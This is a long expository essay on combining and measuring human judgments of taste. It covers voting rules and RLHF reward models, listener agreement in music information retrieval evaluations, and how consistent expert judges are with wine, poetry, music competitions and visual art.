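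Rankings don't show how strongly people feel. If the three curators score A, B and C at 9, 5 and 4, and the other two score them at 5, 7 and 6, A averages 7.4 and B 5.8. Each curator could keep the same ranking but change the scores to 8, 7 and 4 from the three and 2, 8 and 5 from the two. B would then average 7.4 and A 5.6.

The evaluator should therefore choose the rule according to the decision. A restaurant that will play one list to customers with mixed tastes has good reason to prefer B, which nobody ranks last. A restaurant deciding whether to replace the agent that made B with the one that made A should ask the panel to compare only those two. The Borda count is a poor choice for finding an agent with distinctive taste. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that it favours bland options over ones people either love or hate.

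The Borda count also rewards insincere voting. If the three curators who prefer A insincerely rank B last, A keeps its six wins, C rises to five and B drops to four. A curator who knows which agent made which playlist, and wants a particular agent to win, could easily do this.

Near-duplicates cause a related problem, and AI systems produce a lot of them. If A and B are tested against ten slight variations on C, B's lead grows from 7–6 to 52–33 even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives each item less weight the more items there are like it. This requires a definition of how close two items are. For playlists, someone has to decide whether the same thirty songs in a new order count as a copy or a different work.

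### Learning from hidden differences

These results also apply to training AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a system to score highly on a reward model, which they usually fit to pairwise comparisons with a Bradley–Terry formula. Conitzer and colleagues argue that these developers are already combining conflicting preferences, and should decide openly who gives the feedback, what form it takes and which rule they use to combine it.

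Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that developers by default rank options by Borda count, here the average probability of beating another option. They call anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". This includes the rater's identity, the criterion they had in mind and their momentary lapses. In the playlist example, David's taste, Ben's lunch service and Anna's wavering are all hidden context. The authors proved that a Bradley–Terry fit produces the Borda ranking, assuming unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model free to give each option any score, with a small penalty on large scores.

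They also compared this ranking with a ranking by average utility, meaning the average value of each option to raters. The two rankings agree if hidden context adds independent, identically distributed variation to each option's utility and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. They can differ when some options divide people and others do not, which is common in matters of taste. The Borda count in effect averages an option's percentile among all the options for each rater, rather than its utility, which reduces the influence of intense likes and dislikes. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for poor students, so the reward model gives that information a lower score, although it matters enormously to the few who need it.

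Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any method that turns anonymous comparisons into one fixed set of scores will misorder average utilities for some population, even with unlimited data. Extra information about each person can help. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between two camps with strong, opposing preferences. Under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of rater. Evaluators should therefore have each curator judge several pairs and record who gave which answer.

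The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to predict a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution marks an option on which hidden context matters. They tested the method on a public dataset in which some raters had judged chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model was not told which criterion applied. The share of the variation in scores that the text itself explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were mixed.

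They then ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each distribution, which penalises answers that do badly under either criterion. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. A second version of the method, which predicts probabilities for a set of fixed score levels, reduced this to 13% but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%.

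For taste, the distributions are more useful than this cautious way of choosing. They could show an evaluator which playlists divide the curators, whereas choosing by the worst likely reaction would favour inoffensive playlists even more than the Borda count does. But a wide distribution has several possible causes, including careless raters, so the evaluator still needs repeated ratings to identify the cause. The version with means and standard deviations also cannot represent a cycle, because the option with the higher mean is always the favourite.

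### Broken voting axioms

A reward model has to score outputs that nobody has compared, so it computes scores from features of the output. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and tests it against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank one option above another if every rater prefers the first. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if it can produce one.

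A Bradley–Terry fit with a free score for each option meets the Pareto condition. Ge and colleagues proved that a fit that scores options by weighted features can break both axioms, even with every rater's full ranking, and that the same is true of a broad class of similar methods. This happens because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons. In their proof, two options differ only slightly and every rater prefers the same one. The weights that best fit the larger disagreements about other options give a higher score to the one no rater prefers, and correcting that small mistake would make the overall fit worse.

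They also constructed a rule that satisfies both axioms, based on the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an option beats by majority. Their version fills the ranking from the top down, giving each place to the highest-scoring option that some set of weights can put there. It never contradicts a unanimous preference. They emphasise that the work is theoretical and was not meant to outperform existing training methods. The proof shows that violations are possible but does not estimate how common they are.

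Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy later found that unanimity also fails in richer types of model. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy also showed that suitable weights on the comparisons restore both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that broke the axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real preferences, including data with cycles. *Differential Voting* (2026) offers training objectives that correspond to other voting rules, so developers can choose a rule deliberately.

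### How much welfare can be lost

Breaking an axiom may reduce people's utility only slightly. Gölz and colleagues measured the possible loss as distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the method selects. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user's choices follow a personal Bradley–Terry model. A parameter β sets how reliably users pick the option they value more. A user comparing the best possible option with the worst picks the better one 99% of the time at β = 5 and 73% of the time at β = 1.

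If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options, however many users take part. The proof uses a small minority who love one option and a majority who slightly prefer everything else. With the right group sizes, every pair splits evenly, so the comparisons contain no trace of the option with by far the highest average utility.

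The Borda count has a distortion of at most D², and with three or more options its worst case is strictly above D. At β = 5, the best option could have up to 6.4 times the average utility of the Borda winner, and no method can guarantee a ratio below about 2.5. At β = 1, these figures fall to 1.17 and 1.08, because how often less decisive users choose an option depends more directly on how much they prefer it. All these figures are for the worst possible population, and a typical panel could lose much less.

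A rule called maximal lotteries achieves the best possible guarantee, D. It selects options at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other selection would beat it on average in pairwise votes. For the cycle among Ben, Chiara and David, it selects each playlist a third of the time, which a restaurant could do by rotating them. With the five curators, it always selects A. The marks behind the five rankings could favour either playlist, so the rule's better guarantee does not make A the better choice for that panel.

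During training, developers usually keep the system close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues showed that under this constraint, the loss from RLHF can grow exponentially with β. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attributed this growth to a mismatch between the outputs that people compared and the outputs that the original system tends to produce. They analysed a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards and found that, without this mismatch, its loss stays within a constant factor of the best possible.

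### When one ranking is enough

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice, despite breaking many axioms, because developers usually pay for only one judgment per comparison. If exactly one person judges each pair, and the model can give each option any score, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever the data contain one. This defence is weaker than it seems because the "majority" on each pair is a single person, who may not share most people's view. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental" and a result of limited budgets.

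They also show that if several people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority verdict, the fit follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat. For the five curators, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. The same model puts B first when trained on all fifteen votes and A first when trained on the three majority verdicts. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take majority votes before training, so this seemingly minor step in data preparation determines the voting rule.

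A better defence of single rankings is that the rules often agree. If one of three agents beats each rival in more than two thirds of an equal number of comparisons, it also has the highest Borda count. With ten agents the threshold is 90%, though in practice much smaller leads are usually enough. The rules give different results mainly when agents are close or opinion is divided, which is when a single ranking is least informative anyway.

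An evaluator can check this with little extra work by publishing the votes on every pair next to the ranking, looking for cycles, and comparing the actual vote shares with those the fitted model predicts. The evaluator can also recompute the ranking with a second rule and with one agent left out. If the order stays the same, a single ranking is adequate. If it changes, as it does for A and B when C withdraws, the evaluator has to say which decision the ranking is for.

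## Listening experiments in music information retrieval

Music information retrieval is the field that builds systems to search, label, compare and recommend music. Since 2005, its researchers have compared their systems in an annual campaign called the Music Information Retrieval Evaluation eXchange (MIREX). In its music similarity task, a system receives a song and has to find others that sound like it. An agent that has found one good song for the restaurant faces much the same problem when it looks for 29 more. Only listeners can judge whether two songs sound alike, so the organisers asked people to grade the results.

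### How the similarity task worked

Jones, Downie and Ehmann, in *Human Similarity Judgments*, analysed the grades from the first round, in 2006. That round had five steps:

1. Six systems received the same 5,000 songs, and each computed a distance between every two of them.
2. The organisers drew 60 songs at random as queries and took the five songs that each system placed closest to each query. They excluded cover versions and songs by the query's own artist.
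3. They merged the systems' lists, which left 1,629 different pairs of a query and a candidate.
4. Twenty-four volunteers from the research community listened to the pairs without knowing which system had proposed which song. Three people graded each pair.
5. Each grader chose a category (not similar, somewhat similar or very similar) and gave a score from 0 to 10. A system's result was the average score of its candidates.

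The instructions said only that the songs should "sound" similar. All three graders chose the same category for 30% of the pairs, and kappa was 0.21. One grader never chose "very similar", while another chose "somewhat similar" more than 78% of the time.

In a parallel task, graders compared melodies and were told to ignore timbre and instrumentation. Kappa was 0.37, and Jones and colleagues attributed the difference from the general similarity task partly to the clearer question. But when they merged "somewhat" and "very" similar into one category, kappa was 0.30 for general similarity and 0.32 for melody. Most of the difference therefore came from how graders separated those two ratings. The melody task also used different music, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the question.

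Jones and colleagues warned that a single grader could skew the results and suggested that two might be enough. From 2007 the organisers used one grader per pair, 100 queries instead of 60, and 30-second clips. This covered more music but made it impossible to measure agreement between graders from then on.

### Flexer's upper bound

*On inter-rater agreement in audio music similarity* (Flexer, 2014) used the 2006 grades to estimate the best score a system could get. The three sets of scores correlated at 0.37 to 0.43, so one set explained only 14% to 18% of the variance in another. Each set mixes scores from several of the 24 graders, so some of this disagreement probably came from graders using the scale differently. Flexer recommended adjusting for these differences in future rounds.

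Flexer then took the 333 cases in which a grader had scored a pair between 9 and 10. The other graders gave those pairs an average of 6.54. He concluded that this, equivalent to 65.4 on a scale of 100, was the highest average any system could reach, because a pair that sounds like a nearly perfect match to one listener will sound less similar to others.

The table gives the best system's average in each round. *The Problem of Limited Inter-rater Agreement in Modelling Music Similarity* (Flexer and Grill, 2016) added the 2014 result. There was no similarity task in 2008.

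| Year | Best average score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 43.0 |
| 2007 | 56.8 |
| 2009 | 64.6 |
| 2010 | 56.6 |
| 2011 | 58.6 |
| 2012 | 53.2 |
| 2013 | 55.2 |
| 2014 | 49.4 |

The 2009 winner, a system called PS2 that compares timbre and rhythm, scored within a point of the bound, a difference that was not statistically significant. Every other winner scored significantly below the bound. Flexer argued that no system could outperform PS2 under this procedure, because any further improvement would be indistinguishable from the differences between graders.

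### Whether 6.5 is a maximum

The correlation between graders almost entirely explains the figure of 6.54. The average of all scores in 2006 was 3.93, and the scores between 9 and 10 averaged 9.6, which is 5.67 points higher. If two graders' scores correlate at 0.40 and have the same spread, the second grader should score those pairs 0.40 × 5.67 ≈ 2.3 points above the overall average, or about 6.2. This is regression to the mean. A very high score partly reflects judgments that listeners share and partly one grader's own taste or momentary generosity, and only the shared part helps predict the second grader's score.

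So 6.54 is the score that one grader's highest-rated pairs receive from another grader. A system could score higher by finding pairs that several graders would rate highly. Under the same assumptions, if two graders would give a set of pairs an average of 9.6, a third would give them about 7.2. If ten graders would give that average, the next would give about 8.9. Some such pairs probably exist, because all three graders put 61 of the 2006 pairs in the category "very similar".

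The problem is clearer at the low end of the scale, where pairs that one grader scored below 1 received almost 3 from the others. By Flexer's reasoning, no system could average lower than that, but a system that returned heavy metal for every harpsichord piece surely would.

The real maximum is the average score that a large panel would give to the best five candidates for each query. It depends on the catalogue as well as the graders, because even a perfect answer gets a low score if the catalogue contains nothing that most people find similar to the query. Nobody has measured this maximum, which would take many graders for each of very many pairs. As with the agreement ceiling for labels, a system that agrees with the graders as well as another grader would can still improve.

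PS2's result was still impressive, because its candidates in 2009 scored about as well as the small share of pairs that a human grader had considered nearly perfect in 2006. But 2009 may have been a lucky year. PS2 entered every round until 2014 and was never significantly worse than the winner, even as the winning scores fell to 49. The system and the catalogue stayed the same, so the queries, the graders or both must have caused the fall. Flexer and Grill pooled PS2's scores from all six rounds and got an average 9 points below its 2009 result and significantly below the bound. They acknowledge that 2009 might be an outlier, but they still conclude that the bound has apparently been reached.

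Their significance tests also treat every score as independent, although each grader scored many pairs. On that assumption, PS2's 2009 average would have a margin of error of about 2 points. A drop of 9 points suggests the true uncertainty is much larger.

The lack of progress after 2009 is therefore weak evidence for a ceiling. It may also reflect a lack of new ideas or interest. The task did not run in 2015 because only one team wanted to enter, and that team planned to submit PS2 again.

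### Listening again after two weeks

Nobody in the 2006 round graded the same pair in two sessions, so its data can't show whether listeners agreed with their own earlier grades. Flexer and Lallai measured this in a pilot study, *Can We Increase Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement in Modeling General Music Similarity?* (2019). They chose a more uniform group of listeners, selected the songs carefully and repeated the test after two weeks. Listeners agreed with their own earlier judgments more than with each other.

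Flexer, Lallai and Rašl extended this to two studies with the same two-week gap in *On Evaluation of Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement in Music Recommendation* (2021). Their listeners were of similar age and musical background, and almost all the songs were new to them. One study used songs from five distinct genres and the other used songs from a single genre. In both studies, self-agreement was again higher than agreement between listeners.

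Part of the disagreement is therefore stable, even among people with similar backgrounds hearing unfamiliar songs. Another part is noise. The researchers traced some of it to listeners' mood during the test, which affected how well they repeated their own judgments, so an evaluator who tests curators twice should record their mood or at least keep the conditions alike.

Agreement was lower in the single-genre study. Flexer and colleagues' explanation is that listeners seem to judge similarity largely by genre, which interviews in the pilot also suggested. The result is also consistent with the fact that a narrow range of items usually lowers agreement, even if nobody's taste changes. Flexer had earlier guessed the opposite, that agreement would be higher in a more homogeneous collection.

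Genre also affects how to interpret a good MIREX score. Flexer cites a 2008 analysis in which measures based only on genre labels correlated highly with the human grades. A system could therefore score well on a catalogue of ten genres mainly by recognising genre, which is of little use when choosing tracks for a restaurant that has already asked for two hours of jazz.

### When systems agree with experts more than experts do

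People can disagree about the chords in a song, even though naming them seems more objective than judging similarity because the musicians played particular notes. The opening chord of the Beatles' "A Hard Day's Night" has been given many different names, and the guitarist Gary Moore once disputed the fingering with George Harrison, who had played it. In *Annotator subjectivity in harmony annotations of popular music*, Koops, de Haas and colleagues (2019) measured how common such disagreement is. Two guitarists and two pianists, all professional musicians with music degrees, each labelled every beat of the same 50 pop songs by ear.

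The four experts used 290 different chord labels, of which only 56 appeared in the work of all four. On average, two experts agreed on the root, the note that gives a chord its name, for only 76% of a song's duration. Their labels matched for 73% when the comparison distinguished only major and minor chords, and for 54% when it included sevenths and the lowest note.

Some of this disagreement came from the instructions, in which Koops and colleagues asked each expert for the labels that best suited their own instrument. In Rick James's "Super Freak", the guitarists more often wrote down the guitar's chords and the pianists the piano's. Procedure also affects agreement. Koops and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two researchers agreed on 94% of roots, but only after discussing their labels and correcting what they considered errors.

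The best automatic systems scored about 10 percentage points above the experts' agreement. Koops and colleagues suggest that the systems had overfitted to the habits of the particular people who wrote their reference labels. The majority effect could also explain the gap, because a system that has learned the most common reading of a sound can match each expert better than the experts match one another.

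The systems' scores are not directly comparable with the 73%, because they measure how well the systems match a published reference, while the 73% measures how well the experts match each other. The reference for the 50 songs came from Billboard, a collection of chart songs, each with one set of labels based on the consensus of two experts. Koops and colleagues also compared their own four experts' labels with this reference.

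| Labels compared | Experts with each other | Experts with the Billboard reference | Best system, two Billboard test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root only | 76% | 77% | 86%, 81% |
| Major and minor | 73% | 77% | 86%, 78% |
| With sevenths | 60% | 63% | 63%, 58% |
| With sevenths and lowest note | 54% | 59% | 61%, 56% |

When both are measured against the same kind of reference, the systems lead the experts by only 1 to 9 points on major and minor chords and do about as well on complex chords. The test sets contain different songs, which could be easier or harder, so even these differences are approximate.

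The experts matched the consensus only slightly better than they matched each other, and the difference was significant only in the last row. This is weak evidence against the majority effect, because a consensus of two people doesn't represent a majority well. A system trained on many songs can learn what experts usually write for a given sound, as the model did in the simulation by Richie and colleagues. The best systems scored between 78% and 88% on major and minor chords across seven collections of songs. Systems that had learned one team's habits should do worse on other teams' labels, unless their developers had trained them on those labels too.

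A direct test would score the systems against each of the four experts on the same 50 songs. If the systems have learned general conventions, they should match each expert better than the other experts do. If they have learned the habits of the Billboard annotators, their lead over the experts should disappear. Both explanations could be partly true, and the published scores do not show how much each contributes.

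### High scores for the wrong reasons

A system can also match human labels without using anything that people hear. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (Sturm and Flexer, 2023) describes a genre-recognition system that relied on infrasound, which is too low for people to hear. The signal apparently got into the recordings when the collection was assembled. Another system seemed to recognise dance rhythms by their tempo, because the two were linked in its test data. Small changes to the audio that make no difference to a listener can make such systems fail.

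An agent that chooses music could have the same weakness. If curators happened to accept songs from louder recordings, the agent could match their choices by preferring loud files. To check for this, evaluators could change only the volume and see whether the agent's choices change, since more agreement data of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

Small differences between systems can also depend on how the data is divided. Sturm and Flexer trained several simple models to sort 698 ballroom recordings into eight dance styles. On one random division into training and test data, models based on bell-shaped distributions appeared better than models that compare each recording with its nearest neighbours. Over 1,000 random divisions, the best model of the first type did better only about three times in five. Both types were far better than guessing, but a single test was not enough to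 rank them.

Even a real difference may be too small to matter. Urbano, Downie and colleagues (2012), in *How significant is statistically significant?*, asked a large online group of users to compare MIREX systems. Flexer and Grill report that some statistically significant differences made no practical difference to these users. This can happen because even a small difference becomes significant with enough scores. If scores vary as much as PS2's did in 2009, about 4,800 independent scores per system are enough to make a gap of one point out of 100 significant.

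Urbano and colleagues also found that at most 80% of users called two systems equally good. The rest preferred one of them, and collecting more data would not make them indifferent. Evaluators should therefore report how many listeners prefer each system, alongside the difference in average score.

Flexer repeats a stronger criticism of the MIREX scores, which compares the disagreement between graders with the gap between systems. In 2006, two graders' scores for the same pair of songs differed by more than 20 points out of 100 in over half of cases, while only 17 points separated the best and worst systems in 2012. The second figure is a difference between averages, and averaging hundreds of scores can reveal a gap much smaller than the usual difference between two people. The comparison is more relevant to a single listener, who may well prefer the lower-ranked system's choice for a particular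 song.

### Asking about one attribute at a time

Flexer's main recommendation was to ask graders about a specific quality of the music instead of general similarity. Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches*, did this with 300 sets of three short excerpts, a reference and two candidates. Participants compared melody, harmony, rhythm, voice and timbre separately, each time choosing the candidate that better matched the reference, or neither. The 83 participants were mostly trained or professional musicians, and at least three judged each set.

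Agreement averaged 81.6% for melody and 75.0% for harmony. These figures appear to be the share of participants who gave the most common answer, excluding ties. Three people guessing at random among three answers would average 71% on that measure. Kappa is more informative because it corrects for chance agreement. It was about 0.60 for melody, excluding one set of AI-generated music, compared with 0.21 for general similarity in the 2006 MIREX round.

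Batlle-Roca and colleagues conclude that listeners agreed because the question was narrower, but their design cannot establish this because nobody judged the overall similarity of the same excerpts. The material also made agreement easier, since half of the sets paired the reference with a song from a known plagiarism case or with another version of the same work. The researchers warn that listeners might disagree again, as they had before, if the pairs were chosen randomly. They also excluded five people who did badly on control questions with expected answers.

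The AI-generated set shows how much the material matters. The researchers used the music generator Stable Audio Open to make a closer and a looser imitation of each of 120 references. Participants answered "neither" 52% to 64% of the time, and kappa was at most 0.19 for every attribute. The questions were as narrow as before, but the imitations contained distortions and often resembled the reference too little for participants to choose between them.

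Even when a question is narrow, listeners need a shared understanding of what it means. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), untrained listeners in three countries rated how salty, sweet, bitter and sour pieces of music sounded. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15 in Japan, 0.19 in Argentina and 0.10 in Italy. "How salty is this?" is a narrower question than "how similar are these?", but people have no shared convention for what makes music sound salty.

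In *Using perceptually defined music features in music information retrieval* (2014), listeners who rated individual musical features agreed less on complex ones, such as harmonic complexity, than on simpler ones. Their average ratings were still highly reliable for most features.

Separate attributes are useful for comparing systems even where agreement is modest, because they reveal differences that a single similarity score would hide. Batlle-Roca and colleagues tested four automatic similarity measures against the human choices. A measure designed to find cover songs best matched people's judgments of melody and harmony, while two measures based on general audio features did better on rhythm, timbre and voice.

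### From similarity to taste

All these experiments measure what people hear rather than whether they think the music is good. Chiara and David could agree completely about a song's melody, rhythm and timbre and still disagree about whether to play it at dinner. Much of their taste lies in how they weigh these qualities against each other, which separate questions about each quality don't measure. High agreement on attributes is therefore weak evidence that people will agree on a playlist.

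MIREX came closer to a curation task in 2014, when it asked teams to build websites that help people find background music for a short video. Evaluators rated the whole experience of using each site. Flexer and Grill report that the three entries were hard to separate statistically, and that differences between the websites may have hidden differences in the music systems behind them. Evaluators have a clearer question to answer when the music has a purpose, but rating a complete product makes them judge more things at once.

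An experiment on curation could avoid this by presenting every system's music in the same way. Curators would hear each playlist with the restaurant in mind, choose the one they would use, and describe its mood, energy and familiarity separately. Repeating the experiment two weeks later would show which choices are stable, and the descriptions would show whether Chiara and David hear the songs differently or hear them the same way but want different things for the restaurant.

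## How consistent expert judges are in other arts

If Hume was right that good critics reach a joint verdict, experts should agree with one another more than non-experts do, and each expert should give the same verdict when judging the same work twice. Researchers have tested these predictions on poems, collages, wines, piano performances and abstract paintings.

### The consensual assessment technique

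Psychologists who study creativity have to score poems and drawings without a settled definition of creativity. In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique, which treats a work as creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is.

*A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) describes the consensual assessment technique. Researchers collect works that people made for the same task, then ask judges with experience in the field to rate how creative each one is. The judges apply their own idea of creativity, without a definition, training or discussion. They rate the works relative to one another, so they compare an art student's drawing with the other students' drawings, not with Picasso's. Each judge sees the works in a different random order. When the task is new, the judges also rate qualities such as technical skill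 and aesthetic appeal, so that researchers can check whether the creativity ratings measure something separate from these. The researchers use the average ratings only if the judges agree well enough.

Judges who never confer cannot copy one another's mistakes, and showing each judge the works in a separate random order keeps tiredness from affecting the same work in every judge's ratings. However, relative ratings cannot show whether any of the works is good, because the best of thirty dull playlists would still come first.

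In one of Amabile's studies, several groups of judges rated collages made by children. Reliability was 0.88 for art teachers and 0.73 for psychologists, both above the usual minimum of 0.70. But these figures are for a whole panel, and they rise as judges are added. Amabile's panels had between 3 and 21 judges, and she advised basing the number largely on how many are needed to reach acceptable agreement. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a panel of 21 reaches 0.70 even if the ratings of any two judges correlate at only 0.10.

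### Experts compared with novices

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) asked ten expert poets and 106 college students to rate more than 200 poems. The table shows the reliabilities that Cseh and Jeffries report and the correlation between two judges that each implies under the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Panel | Reliability of the panel | Implied correlation between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 106 students | 0.94 | 0.13 |
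| 10 students | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 10 poets | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The full group of students appears more reliable than the poets only because it is so large. In panels of equal size, the poets agree much more, so they share more of a standard for poetry than the students do. But two poets' ratings correlate at only 0.33, which means one poet's ratings explain about 11% of the variation in another's. Roughly 35 to 45 students would be as reliable as ten poets, though their average would measure what students like. Cseh and Jeffries conclude that novices' ratings usually match experts' ratings too weakly to replace them.

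How much expertise helps depends on the kind of work being judged. Novices and experts agreed more about short stories than about poems. People with intermediate knowledge could stand in for experts when judging writing, but not when judging engineering designs. Amabile found that artists were not clearly better than other people at judging collages, perhaps because collages are simple enough for most people to know something about them. Film critics' ratings correlated very highly with novices' ratings, but the critics gave much lower marks, so a 6 from a critic may be higher praise than a 7 from a novice. Choosing music for a restaurant is probably closer to judging collages than to judging engineering designs, since many people have chosen music for guests.

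*Warm, lively, rough?* tests Hume's view more directly. In the study, 50 art history students and 50 psychology students rated three abstract artworks on 14 scales, then rated them again at least two days later. The art history students scored about three times as high on a test of art knowledge. In ratings of liking, private taste made up 81% of stable taste for the art history students and 91% for the psychology students. But across all 14 scales, the private share was lower for the art history students on eight and higher on six, close to what chance would produce.

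Three artworks give only a rough estimate of shared taste, and students are not the practised critics Hume had in mind. The private share also excludes noise, so the art historians may have repeated their own ratings more consistently without affecting it. The clearest difference was between the questions, with a private share for the two groups together of 34% for whether an artwork seemed warm or cold and 86% for whether people liked it.

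### A tasting panel that measured its own agreement

In *TasteBench*, Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues (2026) analysed untrained consumers' ratings of how closely 215 plant-based meat and dairy products resembled the animal products they imitated. Agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.077), even though this question is narrower than whether a product tastes good. The average ratings were still fairly reliable, with a split-half reliability of 0.825, because each product had at least 100 ratings.

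The researchers also calculated how often a taster put two products of the same type in the same order as the average of the other tasters. Guessing would match that order 50% of the time. The median taster matched it 65% of the time, a panel of three 68.5% and a panel of five 72.5%. Many small brands rely on three to five untrained employees, and a panel of that size would order more than a quarter of pairs differently from the average.

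The best AI system reached 66.1% on the same pairs, which made it about as good as a typical single taster. That is a low standard, because single tasters agree so little. They probably disagree partly because competing imitations of the same food may differ only slightly. The study included no trained tasters, so it cannot show how much training would help.

### Tasting the same wine three times

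Wine competitions provide evidence of noise in expert judgments, in addition to any stable differences in taste between experts. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four expert judges received 30 wines, including triplicate samples poured from the same bottle. The judges did not know which samples were identical.

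Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave one sample of a wine a bronze and another sample of the same wine a gold. Differences in taste between judges or in quality between wines cannot explain these changes, because the same judge was scoring the same wine. The medal groups somewhat exaggerate the inconsistency, since two nearly equal scores can fall on either side of a boundary, but this cannot explain a jump from bronze to gold.

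Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, possibly because a bad wine often has a recognisable fault, while good wines differ in ways that are harder to identify. If the same is true of music, curators will be more consistent in rejecting unsuitable songs than in choosing the best of several good playlists. An evaluator could check this by giving curators the same playlist twice under different names.

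### The order of appearance

At the Queen Elisabeth competition in Belgium, one of the most demanding in classical music, a jury ranks violinists or pianists. *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* (Flôres and Ginsburgh, 1996) found that the final ranking depended on the day a musician performed, especially in the piano contests. Those who appeared first were less likely to rank near the top, and those who played on the fifth day were more likely to.

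This cannot be because weaker pianists play first, since the organisers assign the order at random. In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours used this random order as a natural experiment, with data from eleven piano competitions.

Adding more judges would not correct an order effect. If playing first lowers a pianist's score by half a point with every juror, the average of a hundred jurors is still half a point too low. Averaging does reduce errors that differ from judge to judge, such as the wine judges' inconsistency. Amabile gave each judge a separate random order, so order effects also differ between judges and averaging reduces them too. Jurors at a live competition all hear the performers in the same order, but a listening test can use recordings to give each juror a different one.

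Pianists who score well in the competition go on to more successful careers, but this is poor evidence that the jury chose the best pianists, because a high score itself contributes to later success. *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001) found this by using the order of appearance to separate the effect of the score from that of ability.

Asmat, Borowiecki and Law compared expert and public judgments in classical music competitions where a jury ranks the finalists and the audience votes for its own prize. Juries were less likely to rank women and musicians from the host country first, but neither characteristic was related to winning the audience prize. Winning the audience prize predicted winning future competitions, while coming first with the jury did not.

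The audience's choice predicted what other experts would prefer better than the first jury's verdict did, which suggests that a jury's choice of first place contains a good deal of noise or local bias. This is some evidence against the view that only qualified judges count, but it does not prove that audiences have better taste, because juries usually decide the later competitions too.

### Why people agree more about faces than about art

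Some disagreement between judges reflects stable differences in taste rather than noise or bias, and the amount varies with what they are judging. In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp introduced the beholder index, which measures how much of people's stable taste is private rather than shared, and applied it to faces. According to Leder and colleagues, he found that private and shared taste contributed about equally. For women judging men, the private share was 37% or 53%, depending on the version of the index, both well below the roughly 75% that Leder and colleagues later found for abstract art.

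*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared people's preferences for five kinds of image. Their preferences were largely similar for faces and natural landscapes, but differed strongly for artworks and for the exteriors and interiors of buildings. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors. They agreed with each other significantly more about the landscapes, but each person's repeated judgments were equally consistent for both, so careless rating cannot explain the lower agreement about buildings.

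*Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018) also found this pattern without asking for ratings. In another task, people pressed keys rapidly to keep an image on the screen, and they again agreed most about faces, followed by landscapes.

Vessel and colleagues suggest that people come to value similar features in faces and landscapes because these matter for everyone's everyday decisions in similar ways. Most people have no such shared practical use for the features of a painting. An earlier explanation, which *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* attributes to Vessel and Rubin, is that people agree when an image means the same thing to them. A photograph of a beach reminds many viewers of similar experiences, but they have to find their own meaning in an abstract painting.

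Leder and colleagues cite evidence that people agree more about paintings of recognisable things than about abstract ones. Because paintings of recognisable things have no more practical use, this favours shared meaning as the explanation. Buildings are harder for both explanations to account for, since people live in them and usually recognise what they are for.

People also predict others' taste better for some objects than for others. In Leder and colleagues' experiment, some women rated faces and abstract artworks by their own taste, while others guessed what other people would like. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for abstract artworks. A curator choosing for an audience may therefore be most likely to misjudge its taste where opinions differ most.

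The shares depend on the images and the raters. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) analysed ratings by Australian twins. Stable differences between individuals explained 69% of the variation for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. These are shares of all the variation, including noise, so they are not directly comparable with the shares of stable taste above. The study also excluded people whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5, which reduced the noise. People agreed more about scenes than about faces, the reverse of what Vessel and colleagues found, but in both studies they agreed least about abstract images.

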